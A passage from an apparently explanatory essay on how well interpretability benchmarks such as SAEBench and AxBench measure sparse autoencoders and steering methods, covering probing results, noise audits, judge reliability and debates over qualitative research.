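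For each dataset, they found the SAE features whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a probe on those. The baselines were five standard methods, including logistic regression, applied to the raw activations. To imitate how a practitioner would choose a method, they picked the one that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data. They did this once with only the baselines and once with SAE probes added, which should improve the test result if SAEs are useful.

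With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no average improvement when data was scarce or imbalanced, where they had seemed more likely to help because features that already match concepts should need fewer examples. When some training labels were wrong, SAE probes did worse than logistic regression.

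They also tended to generalize worse than logistic regression to a different kind of text. One feature, labeled "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers translated the text into French, its score fell to 0.64.

An earlier Anthropic study by Trenton Bricken and others had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline can create such an advantage. When their SAE probes and the baselines both used only the last token of each text, the SAE probes beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. This rose to 19.6% when only the SAE probes could use the whole text, and fell to 8.7% when the baselines also had a good way to use it.

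SAE features did help the researchers notice problems in the data. One feature that responded to ungrammatical sentences repeatedly conflicted with the labels in CoLA, GLUE's grammar task, and often seemed to be correct. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the CoLA labels the researchers sampled. They later found that ordinary logistic regression exposed the same errors, although the SAE feature was more accurate on the mislabeled sentences.

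They also compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs made slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Probing is only a proxy for usefulness. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a model's true features might help a probe only a little, because ordinary methods already work well. Their result is strong evidence against using current SAEs to detect a concept when labeled examples exist, but it provides much less evidence about using them to search for concepts nobody has labeled.

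### How noisy the new scores are

SAEBench became the standard way to evaluate SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined whether SAEBench could distinguish better SAEs from worse ones. This criticism came from one of SAEBench's co-authors.

The audit covers sparse probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, but not unlearning or absorption. It also covers sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that was added to SAEBench after publication and uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets instead of five.

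Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE, which had about 65,000 features and was trained on Gemma 2 2B. Only the random seed changed, so any difference between the runs had to come from the test.

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL (disentangling) | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
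| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column shows how far apart two SAEs' scores must be, with one run each, before the gap is unlikely to be noise. If one run has standard deviation $s$, the difference between two runs has standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$. Because Chanin estimated $s$ from only five runs, the 95% threshold uses the $t$-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which gives a multiplier of 2.78:

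$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s.$$

For TPP with 50 features deleted, the threshold is $3.93 \times 0.021 \approx 0.083$. Suppose that an existing SAE scores the average, 0.094, and a researcher's new design scores 0.150. The new score is 60% higher, but the gap of 0.056 is below the threshold. The new design would have to score at least 0.177, almost double the average, to be reliably better, or at most 0.011 to be reliably worse.

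By Chanin's formula, averaging three runs of each SAE lowers the threshold to about $2.3s$, or 0.048, and averaging five lowers it to about $1.5s$, or 0.031. (Chanin's text gives $1.6s$ and $1.0s$, which do not match the formula.) With five runs each, the gap of 0.056 would exceed the threshold. The noise also varies between models. For SAEs on GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.1, the standard deviations for this version of TPP were only 0.006 and 0.003, so the thresholds would be about 0.024 and 0.012.

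### Similar SAEs

A test must respond to real differences as well as have low noise. Chanin trained four very different SAEs, two BatchTopK (a variant of TopK) and two Matryoshka, and tested them at 28 points during training. Chanin also trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in $n$, the number of nested groups drawn at each training step, which ranged from 1 to 4. Each of these was trained three times from different random starting points. Researchers refining a design usually have to choose between versions this similar.

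SCR and TPP sometimes gave lower scores the longer an SAE trained. With 50 or more features deleted, TPP fell during training for all four SAEs, even though they were very different from each other. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even with 10 features deleted, the setting Chanin treats as standard. The reconstruction scores, sae-probes and automated interpretability all improved with training, as expected. If a test scores a half-trained SAE higher than a fully trained one, it is probably measuring something other than quality.

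For the four similar SAEs, Chanin calculated how much of the variation in each score came from the version of the SAE, and how much from the random starting point or from fluctuations during training. If the version had no effect, its share would exceed 20% less than one time in a thousand. It exceeded 20% for only seven of the 34 scores: sae-probes with one and with five features, RAVEL's disentangling score, and four scores that Chanin groups under reconstruction, although one of these is the fraction of features that are ever active. The 34 scores are not independent, since many are the same test with a different number of features.

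Reconstruction scores, which SAEBench was supposed to improve on, were therefore the most dependable way to tell similar SAEs apart. Their consistency does not make them a better guide to usefulness. The dependable scores also conflicted. Reconstruction error favored $n = 1$ from all three starting points, while sae-probes with five features favored $n = 2$.

Chanin also checked whether the tests ranked SAEs in the same order, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average correlation between tests was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the four similar ones. For the similar SAEs, rankings on one test therefore barely helped predict rankings on another.

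Some disagreement is expected because the metrics are meant to measure different qualities, which is why Karvonen and colleagues declined to merge them. But it is hard to explain why sparse probing with one feature and with ten features ranked the similar SAEs in partly opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.4. Each ranking covers only four SAEs, so any single correlation is imprecise, but the low average correlation fits the finding that most of the scores were dominated by noise.

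### SAEs with known features

A test could be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked this with artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. Some were arranged in hierarchies, so that a specific feature could be active only when a more general one was. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on these activations, each with room for 4,096 features, and compared what they learned with the true features:

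$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} |\cos(w_j, d_{\pi(j)})|.$$

Here $w_j$ is the direction of a learned feature, $d_{\pi(j)}$ is the true direction paired with it, and $m$ is the number of pairs. The pairing $\pi$ gives the best overall match. The result is 1 if the SAE recovered every direction exactly. A good test should rank the SAEs in roughly the same order as this measure.

| Test | Correlation with the true ranking |
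|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 / 4 / 16 features | 0.70 / 0.76 / 0.49 |
| TPP, 10 / 100 / 500 features deleted | −0.03 / 0.46 / 0.60 |
| SCR, 10 / 100 / 500 features deleted | 0.65 / −0.15 / −0.64 |

Sparse probing did reasonably well, although with 16 features nearly every SAE scored above 99%, so the test could no longer distinguish them. TPP scores with 10 features deleted were unrelated to quality. They tracked quality better when Chanin tested features that the SAEs lacked the capacity to learn, which suggests that TPP was not measuring what it was meant to.

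SCR worked fairly well with 10 features deleted, but with 500 deleted, worse SAEs tended to score higher. Chanin also tested SCR on a perfect SAE, which was built from the first 4,096 true features and output their exact strengths. Even with 10 features deleted, this SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

Chanin concludes that nobody should use SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs. The case against them is strong when many features are deleted and more mixed when few are. Karvonen and colleagues mostly reported results with 20 features deleted. At that setting, TPP rose during training for three of Chanin's four very different SAEs, but it was extremely noisy. Its standard deviation of 0.016 gives a threshold of 0.063, which is higher than its average score of 0.045. Karvonen and colleagues advise testing each design at several levels of sparsity, which should average out some of this noise.

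Some of the tests Chanin prefers can also miss faults. In another experiment, Chanin shuffled the directions in a trained SAE's $W_D$, so that each feature pointed somewhere unrelated to what activated it. Sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability gave almost the same scores as before, because they depend only on when features are active. RAVEL, SCR and TPP scores collapsed. Someone who used only probing and automated interpretability could miss a fault that would ruin any attempt to change a model's behavior with the SAE.

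Matryoshka SAEs came first on five metrics, including SCR and TPP, the two that Karvonen and colleagues had newly adapted for SAEBench. Their advantage on the other three, sparse probing, RAVEL and absorption, remains, but Chanin did not audit absorption. The evidence for Matryoshka SAEs is therefore weaker than it first appeared, though the audit does not show that another design is better.

Since SAEBench was published, other researchers have contributed tests at its creators' invitation. One of these, sae-probes, was the most reliable test in the audit. Chanin attributes its reliability to its many datasets and more careful training of the probes, and recommends similar repairs to the other tests. As with GLUE and HANS, researchers could improve the benchmark once someone had identified a specific fault.

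### What the scores left out

Most of SAEBench's metrics require a concept that researchers have already named and labeled. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that these concepts are a tiny part of what a model represents, and that the metrics may miss insights from studying features by hand. Google DeepMind still considers SAEs powerful for discovering unexpected concepts, but SAEBench doesn't measure such discoveries. It mostly tests SAEs on tasks where an ordinary probe can learn from the labels.

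Automated interpretability covers unlabeled features, but it checks only whether a short description predicts when a feature is active, so a feature for commas could score very well. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, by researchers at EleutherAI, notes that such a score depends on both the clarity of the feature and the skill of the model that describes it.

No SAEBench metric measures whether retraining an SAE would produce the same features. Chanin cites a study by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose in which SAEs trained from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features. This variation matters a great deal if an investigator reports that a model has no feature for deception, because a second SAE might have found one.

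Only the unlearning test deals directly with a danger, and it used just one of the available question sets because Gemma 2 2B answered too few questions correctly on the others. None of the metrics involves a model that lies, hides a goal or behaves differently when tested. AxBench, the next benchmark to test SAEs, concerned steering.

The reconstruction scores measurably affected what researchers built, since most of the 2024 designs were attempts to improve them. It is less clear that the scores drew people away from safety questions. The DeepMind team worked on SAEs because it hoped they would make models readable, and it would probably have done so without a shared score. The team's account suggests that the main harm was delay. Labeled datasets and logistic regression were available throughout 2024, but Kantamneni and colleagues did not publish their comparison until February 2025, sixteen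 months after the first of the eight designs they tested.

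## AxBench: ranking methods for steering models

SAEBench mostly compared SAEs with one another. Much of the belief that SAEs were good for steering came from demonstrations, such as Anthropic's version of Claude that talked constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared SAEs on a large scale with other ways of controlling a model, including telling it what to do in the prompt.

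### How AxBench works

AxBench takes its concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes language models' short descriptions of the features in Google's SAEs for its Gemma models. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 descriptions for each of four sites: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Typical examples are "references to rental services and associated equipment" and "terms related to root in mathematical contexts".

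For each concept, GPT-4o-mini writes 72 replies to ordinary instructions, working the concept into each one. Another 72 replies without the concept provide a contrast. The methods that need training data learn from these examples, which cost less than a cent per concept to produce.

The first test, concept detection, measures whether a method can identify which texts contain a given concept. Some texts are deliberately tricky because they use a related word in a different sense. If the concept is rivers, for example, a text might use "bank" to mean a lender. The score is the probability that the method rates a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

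The second test is steering. The model answers ten everyday instructions while the method pushes it towards the concept. GPT-4o-mini then rates each reply 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contains the concept ($c$), whether it relates to the instruction ($i$) and whether it is fluent ($f$). The reply's score is the harmonic mean of the three,

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}},$$

or 0 if any rating is 0.

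*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a rebuttal of AxBench, includes some real examples. Asked how to say "good evening" in French with a feature for alcohol amplified, Gemma answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning to drink responsibly. The judge gave this 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so the score is $3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5$. With a feature for China amplified, a request for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama produced a guide to Beijing. It got 2 for the concept and 1 for fluency but 0 for the instruction, so its score is 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 1.

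Stronger steering makes replies less relevant to the instruction. Wu and colleagues therefore try 14 strengths for each concept, pick the one that does best on five of the instructions, and report its score on the other five.

### The results

The table gives average detection scores and the steering scores at each site. LoRA and LoReFT take less compute than finetuning the whole model. LoRA trains a small addition to the weights, and LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it.

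| Method | Detection | Steering average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full finetuning | – | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
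| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' own method. It learns one direction $w$ for each concept and uses it for both tests. To detect the concept in an activation $h$, it computes $\max(0, h \cdot w)$. To steer, it adds a multiple of $w$ to $h$. Training adjusts $w$ so that this addition makes the model likely to produce the example replies that contain the concept. Wu and colleagues therefore designed both the test and the steering vector that originally scored best on it, although other groups have since beaten ReFT-r1.

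The SAE features also did badly at detection, scoring 0.695, while a simple classifier that counts words scored 0.914. When Wu and colleagues used the labeled examples to choose a better SAE feature for each concept, detection rose to 0.917, so Neuronpedia's descriptions were often attached to features that detected the concept poorly. But the better detectors steered no better, with an average steering score of 0.157. Linear probes were among the best detectors and steered worse than SAEs. Evidently, a direction that detects a concept is often not the one that makes the model express it. AxBench could show this only because it tests both detection and steering.

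The table has no row for unsteered models. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that baseline for 50 AxBench concepts, on which unsteered Llama, Qwen and Gemma models score between 0.159 and 0.169. Unsteered models can score above zero because a reply may mention the concept anyway, as when a reply about business mentions rental services. The SAE average of 0.165 may therefore be little better than no steering, although the two papers used different setups and their figures are not exactly comparable.

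### Why prompting wins

For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini writes a prompt instructing Gemma to include the concept "even if it doesn't directly answer the question or seems out of context", which is close to what the judge scores. Jørgensen and Hansen call the comparison somewhat unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions. The larger Gemma model follows instructions better, and its prompting scores are about 50% higher than the smaller model's.

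Prompting is the better way to make a chatbot mention a topic, even if the comparison is unfair to SAEs. But prompting doesn't show how the model represents the topic, and it works only if the model follows instructions. Some safety uses of steering involve models that might not follow them, for example when researchers try to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested.

In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a mild version of this problem by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite users' instructions to discourage the concept. Prompting became the weakest method, and vectors that act on every token were the hardest to override. The ranking therefore depends on whether anything in the conversation opposes the steering, and AxBench includes no such opposition.

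### Choosing features that steer

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor labels partly caused the SAEs' low scores. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found another cause. Neuronpedia's labels describe the texts that activate a feature, but amplifying the feature can have a different effect. When they strongly amplified a feature that responded to the word "primary", the model wrote "school" over and over, as if continuing the phrase "primary school". By contrast, amplifying a feature for hair produced a sensible sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

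They devised an output score to find features of the second kind. First they list the 20 tokens that a feature's direction most promotes. Then they amplify the feature while the model reads "In my experience," and look at the model's predictions for the next token. If the best-placed token on the list has rank $r$ and probability $p$, in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, they calculate

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p.$$

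The output score is $P$ with the feature amplified minus $P$ without amplification. Features in early layers mostly respond to the input, features with high output scores appear mostly in later layers, and few features both respond to the input and have high output scores. Arad and colleagues used this finding about how the model works to explain a poor benchmark result.

Arad and colleagues then repeated AxBench's steering test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1. The SAEs scored 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. The researchers describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is true compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 in the AxBench paper. But in their own setup, SAEs scored 0.293 and 0.387 before filtering, so filtering improved the scores by 86% and 21%. The rest of the gain came from differences between their setup and AxBench's.

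Arad and colleagues used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and different instructions. They also averaged each rating over all replies before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each reply and then averages. Suppose a method produces two fluent replies, one of which is all about the concept but ignores the instruction, while the other does the reverse. Under AxBench's rule, both replies score 0, so the method also scores 0. If the ratings are averaged first, they are 1 for concept, 1 for instruction and 2 for fluency, which gives a score of 1.2. Averaging first can never give a lower score than AxBench's rule.

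Filtering also removes concepts from the test, yet Bao and colleagues list the 0.546 in the same column as other methods' published scores, which cover all 500. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* shows how this can mislead. When it counted only concepts on which replies met a minimum quality, raising the minimum increased one method's apparent gain over no steering from 96% to 119%. The steering had not improved, but the stricter rule had excluded concepts that the method handled badly. Those exclusions matter because someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept can't exchange it for an easier one.

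Researchers have continued to study which features can steer a model. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing the features most strongly correlated with a behavior is not the best method. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that 2.7% of features at layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model, and 46% at layer 36, did not respond even at the highest steering strength.

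### The rebuttal

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen challenged AxBench's verdict on SAEs by replacing the labels. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each SAE feature, they measured how much of a post it was active on, and then looked for the tag that matched it best. Their measure of a match is

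$$F = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}.$$

Here $TP$ is the number of tagged posts on which the feature is active enough to count, $FP$ is the number of untagged posts on which it is active enough, and $FN$ is the number of tagged posts on which it is not. The weight $w$ depends on how common the tag is. For a tag on 1% of posts, $w$ is about 10, so a false positive counts about ten times as much as a false negative. They dropped rare tags and features with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs from each forum.

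On several forums, SAE steering roughly matched AxBench's LoRA scores, which were about 0.6 for Gemma 2 9B, but it scored below prompting. The paper's subtitle says that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". They do outperform weak baselines such as difference-in-means, judging by AxBench's published scores. Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge that SAEs don't outperform prompting.

Several parts of the test had changed.

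| | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 500 per site, sampled from Neuronpedia | Up to 50 per forum, chosen because a feature matches them |
| Labels | Written by a language model | Tags chosen by users |
| Layers of Gemma 2 9B | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| Operation | Add the feature's direction | Hold the feature at a fixed value |
| Strength | Best of 14 for each concept | Best of 20 for each concept |
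| Instructions per concept | 10 | 20 |

Jørgensen and Hansen believed that steering strength was an important difference, because they understood AxBench to have used the same strength for all features. But Wu and colleagues state that they chose the strength separately for each concept. Holding the feature at a fixed value is also unlikely to explain the gain, since the SAEs' average fell from 0.165 to 0.088 when Wu and colleagues tried it.

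As a control, Jørgensen and Hansen ran 100 random Neuronpedia features through their own version of the test, and the results were largely consistent with AxBench's. The improvement must therefore come mostly from the choice of features and labels. Better label wording explains only part of the improvement, because the features they selected steered better than random ones even with the original Neuronpedia labels.

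The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because Jørgensen and Hansen compared SAEs' score on concepts selected to suit SAEs with LoRA's published score on randomly sampled concepts. LoRA might also have scored higher on the new labels, but they did not rerun it. Prompting did score higher, probably because "baseball" is easier for a model to use than a vague description such as "statements about the nature and condition of entities".

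Jørgensen and Hansen did test prompting on the new labels. On the concept rating alone, SAE features scored almost as well as prompting, so the features usually did produce what their labels said. Most of the gap in the overall score must come from the other two ratings, for relevance and fluency. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and don't recommend it for products. They value it as a check on labels, because if a feature labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, the label is unlikely to be a coincidence. They failed to steer a Llama model well with SAEs trained for it.

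The rebuttal's scores cannot be placed in AxBench's ranking, but they affect how to interpret the average of 0.165. It now seems more likely that some SAE features have a lot of control over what a model writes, and that Neuronpedia's labels are a poor way to find them, than that SAE features in general have little control.

### The reliability of the judge

GPT-4o-mini writes the training examples and the steering prompts and also grades the replies, which could favor methods that imitate its style. When Wu and colleagues asked it for a single overall rating, it usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the reply followed the instruction, so they ask for three ratings instead. They don't report any comparison with human raters.

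The ratings for one example in AxBench seem wrong. A model steered strongly towards positive sentiments was asked to explain natural selection, and it wrote about picnics and laughter. AxBench presents this reply as irrelevant to the instruction, but the ratings printed below it are 2 for the instruction and 0 for the concept. The previous example has the same ratings, so this may be a copying error rather than a mistake by the judge.

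Jørgensen and Hansen found clearer mistakes by the judge. When a feature for ornithology was amplified, the model described Walt Disney as a "mousey-looking bird" who grew up among finches and sparrows, but the judge gave the reply 0 for the concept. The judge also gave 0 to a reply steered towards Spain that contained a code comment in Spanish. Under the harmonic mean, a single mistaken 0 makes the reply's overall score 0.

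Such mistakes would matter less if they affected all methods equally. In a small trial, Danish undergraduates gave more generous ratings than GPT-4o-mini on some scales, but Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear sign that the judge favored particular methods. They still think a larger study would be worthwhile. Arad and colleagues suggest that an unstable judge may be one reason why their unfiltered scores were so much higher than AxBench's. In their results, SAEs also did better at layer 31 than at layer 20, the reverse of AxBench's order. Because they changed the judge, the instructions and the averaging together, it is unclear how much the judge contributed to these differences.

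### Methods trained to raise the score

Other researchers tried to close the gap between prompting and other methods. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) lists the best published results for the layer 20 concepts alongside those for its own method, A-PSR.

| Method | How it steers | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | An instruction in the prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
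| ReFT-r1 | One direction, trained on replies with the concept | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS | One direction, trained to prefer replies with the concept to replies without it | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| HyperSteer | A second network that works out the change from a written request | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| A-PSR | One direction in every layer, trained to imitate a prompt | 0.871 | 1.120 |

In less than a year and a half, the best score on the larger model for a method that acts on activations rose from LoReFT's 0.777 to 1.120, which is higher than prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte got there by studying what a prompt does inside the model. They ran the same reply with and without the steering prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. They found that a prompt changes the activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Their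 method therefore replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h + \alpha\,\max(0,\, w \cdot h + b)\,v,$$

where $v$ is the steering direction and a small probe, given by $w$ and $b$, decides how hard to push at each token.

In a test on sycophancy in a small Llama model, A-PSR reproduced a prompt's effect on the later layers more closely than a paraphrase of that prompt did. Researchers had therefore learned something about how prompting works while trying to beat it.

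The lead over HyperSteer on the larger model is only 0.029. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) shows roughly how precise such comparisons are. It tested two methods on the same 500 concepts and put the difference between them at 0.047, with a range of 0.021 to 0.072. One of them, LoRA, scored 0.914 on Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.64 in AxBench. The paper used different instructions and shorter replies, and warns that its figures are not leaderboard scores. Still, the gap between the two LoRA scores makes "as good as LoRA" a doubtful standard.

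On the smaller model, A-PSR's replies were noticeably less relevant to the instruction than prompted ones, but it won because they included more of the concept. The judge checks for relevance, but not whether a steered model can still do other tasks. Bao and colleagues measured this for their method, PrOSV, which adds a vector at only four tokens of the prompt and none of the reply. They compared it with a vector trained the same way but applied to every token, and tested both on school math problems while steering towards AxBench concepts.

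| Method | 2B: AxBench | 2B: math | 9B: AxBench | 9B: math | Qwen 32B: AxBench | Qwen 32B: math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 79.0% | – | 93.0% | – | 97.0% |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 61.0% | 1.075 | 88.6% | 1.060 | 93.4% |
| Vector on every token | 0.769 | 5.6% | 0.886 | 4.2% | 0.982 | 6.9% |
| PrOSV | 0.803 | 50.3% | 0.905 | 66.8% | 1.102 | 79.2% |

On Gemma 2 2B, applying the vector to every token beats prompting on AxBench but leaves the model almost unable to do arithmetic. Better training for the benchmark sometimes made the damage worse. Bao and colleagues trained the vector for Gemma 2 9B in two ways, either on replies with the concept or to prefer those replies to others. The second way raised its AxBench score from 0.821 to 0.886, but accuracy on a multiple-choice exam fell from 54.2% to 41.3%. Goodhart's law would predict this for a score that leaves out something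 users need. The trade-off is avoidable, since PrOSV scores higher than the ordinary vector on all three models and does much less harm. But Bao and colleagues could see this only because they ran tests that AxBench doesn't include. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) proposes a set of evaluations for such side effects, using AxBench's 500 concepts.

### A tool for discovery in a contest over control

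AxBench tested a belief that SAE researchers had not tested properly themselves. SAEs lost to both prompting and difference-in-means. Their defenders could blame the first loss on the model's training to follow instructions, but not the second, because difference-in-means also steers by adding a vector, which it gets from a simple subtraction. Kantamneni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about SAE probes a month later. The rebuttal has not overturned this result, because its improved SAEs also need labeled data.

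The case for SAEs also includes finding concepts that nobody had thought of, not just control. Like MIB, AxBench gives every method the concept in advance, so an SAE gets no credit for such discoveries. AxBench even takes its concepts from SAEs. A supervised method gets a description of something an SAE feature appeared to represent, plus 72 examples of it, and is scored on how well it produces more of it. The concepts are also poorly suited to a study of control. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that they are often very fine-grained and not organized by subject or level of detail, and that AxBench samples its instructions instead of designing them to test particular concepts.

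AxBench therefore justifies abandoning SAEs as a way to control outputs. But it provides little evidence about their use for discovery, so its ranking is not a good reason to give up on SAEs altogether.

There is little evidence that the ranking drew people away from safety research. Heyman and Vandeputte work at Nokia Bell Labs, and most of Bao's team is at Zhejiang University, with others at Ant Group. Both papers are about reliably controlling a model's output, and nothing in them suggests that the researchers would otherwise have been studying deception. The researchers who used AxBench to defend SAEs learned more about what SAE features do.

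The benchmark influenced which of its own questions people pursued. Both Heyman and Vandeputte, and Bao and colleagues, competed on steering and left detection aside, although detecting a concept in a model's activations is closer to monitoring the model for signs of danger. They may have chosen steering because it left new methods more room to stand out. The best steering vector in the original paper averaged 0.543 out of a possible 2, while the best detection methods already reached 0.94 and counting words reached 0.91.

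## Choosing questions without a leaderboard

Much interpretability research has no leaderboard, and some of the field's best-known researchers think it should stay that way for now. Olah and Jermyn argue in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024) that a young science should be suspicious of summary numbers.

### The case against early metrics

Sciences often begin with observations, and measurements come later. Somebody had to discover cells before doctors could count white blood cells. Most researchers train in mature disciplines with trusted measurements, and Olah and Jermyn worry that this gives them the wrong instincts for a field where researchers still argue about whether "features" exist.

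One objection is that a single number hides most of the data. Olah and Jermyn's example is Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that the statistician Francis Anscombe made up. In each, $x$ averages 9, $y$ averages 7.5, the correlation is about 0.82 and the same straight line fits best. But when the datasets are plotted, one is a loose line, another is a smooth curve, the third is a perfect line with a stray point, and in the fourth all but one of the points have the same $x$.

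A number can help researchers choose between hypotheses, but only hypotheses that somebody has thought of. Physicists can design a gravitational wave experiment that would come out differently under general relativity and a specific rival theory. But a physicist in the 1800s could not have tested the right explanation of the Sun's energy, because nobody knew about nuclear physics yet.

Olah and Jermyn are most critical of papers that define a metric, claim that it corresponds to some interesting property, and then measure it very carefully. The error bars make such a paper look rigorous, but they don't show whether the metric tracks the property. Olah and Jermyn call this a kind of cargo-cult science, the physicist Richard Feynman's term for work that imitates the form of science. They think it is popular partly because familiar plots are easy to defend, since anyone who presents data this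 way is "in the very worst case still doing science".

They recommend looking for structure that is too detailed to be an accident. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells would have been convincing even if he had left out hundreds of dull specimens. The researcher still has to rule out other sources of the structure. Some saliency maps, for example, look impressive mainly because they reproduce the input picture, as Adebayo and colleagues found with guided backpropagation.

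Olah and Jermyn admit that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research. Researchers can misinterpret a striking pattern even when it is real. For example, many took the car circuit that Olah and Cammarata found as evidence of superposition, but Cammarata later reinterpreted it. Barez and colleagues find that researchers still often validate interpretability methods through "intuitive plausibility rather than rigorous testing".

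### A better score and worse features

Olah and Jermyn's own cautionary tale concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an attempt by Jermyn and three colleagues to cure shrinkage, the fault that makes an SAE's features weaker than they should be. They replaced the usual sparsity penalty with

$$P(h) = \frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bh),$$

where $h$ is a feature's strength and $A$ and $B$ are constants. The function tanh rises steeply from zero and then levels off. A barely active feature therefore gets pushed towards zero as before, while a strong one feels almost no push. In the earlier example of a single feature whose correct strength is 1, the ordinary penalty gave 0.5. With $A = 1$ and $B = 5$, training minimizes $(1-h)^2 + 0.2\tanh(5h)$, and the minimum is at about 0.9999.

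On the usual scores, the new SAEs offered a better trade-off between the number of active features and the loss recovered, often by a wide margin. But when the researchers looked at the features, they found them "much harder to interpret". Many more of them were active very often, the most frequent on over 10% of the data.

The sparsity score could not show this because it is an average. Suppose an SAE has 20,000 features, each active on 0.25% of tokens, so that an average of 50 are active per token. If 200 features were instead each active on 10% of tokens and the other 19,800 on 0.15%, the average would be $20 + 29.7 = 49.7$. The score would be slightly better despite the 200 features that are active far more often.

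The team tried a wide range of values for $A$ and $B$ and several changes to the SAE's architecture, but could not fix the problem and dropped the idea. A group competing on the curve could have published the method as the state of the art. Anthropic reported the failure in a collection of informal notes, which it asks readers to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

The episode is a good argument for inspecting features but a weaker one against metrics, because once the researchers knew what was wrong, they could measure it by counting how often each feature was active. They also returned to the penalty they had rejected, describing a recipe in January 2025 that combined a tanh penalty with JumpReLU on their website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. In *Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning*, other Anthropic researchers (Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues) acknowledge that they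 have no gold standard for judging an SAE and use its training loss as "a useful proxy".

### Fashion instead of scores

Christopher Potts of Stanford, who co-created AxBench and so has a stake in the argument, made the opposite case in 2026. Potts sympathizes with Olah and Jermyn but thinks that a field without benchmarks follows fashion. In such a field, famous groups get attention whatever they do, while everyone else has to keep justifying their assumptions. If an unconventional idea does well on a benchmark, people are likely to listen. The best example is AlexNet's success in 2012.

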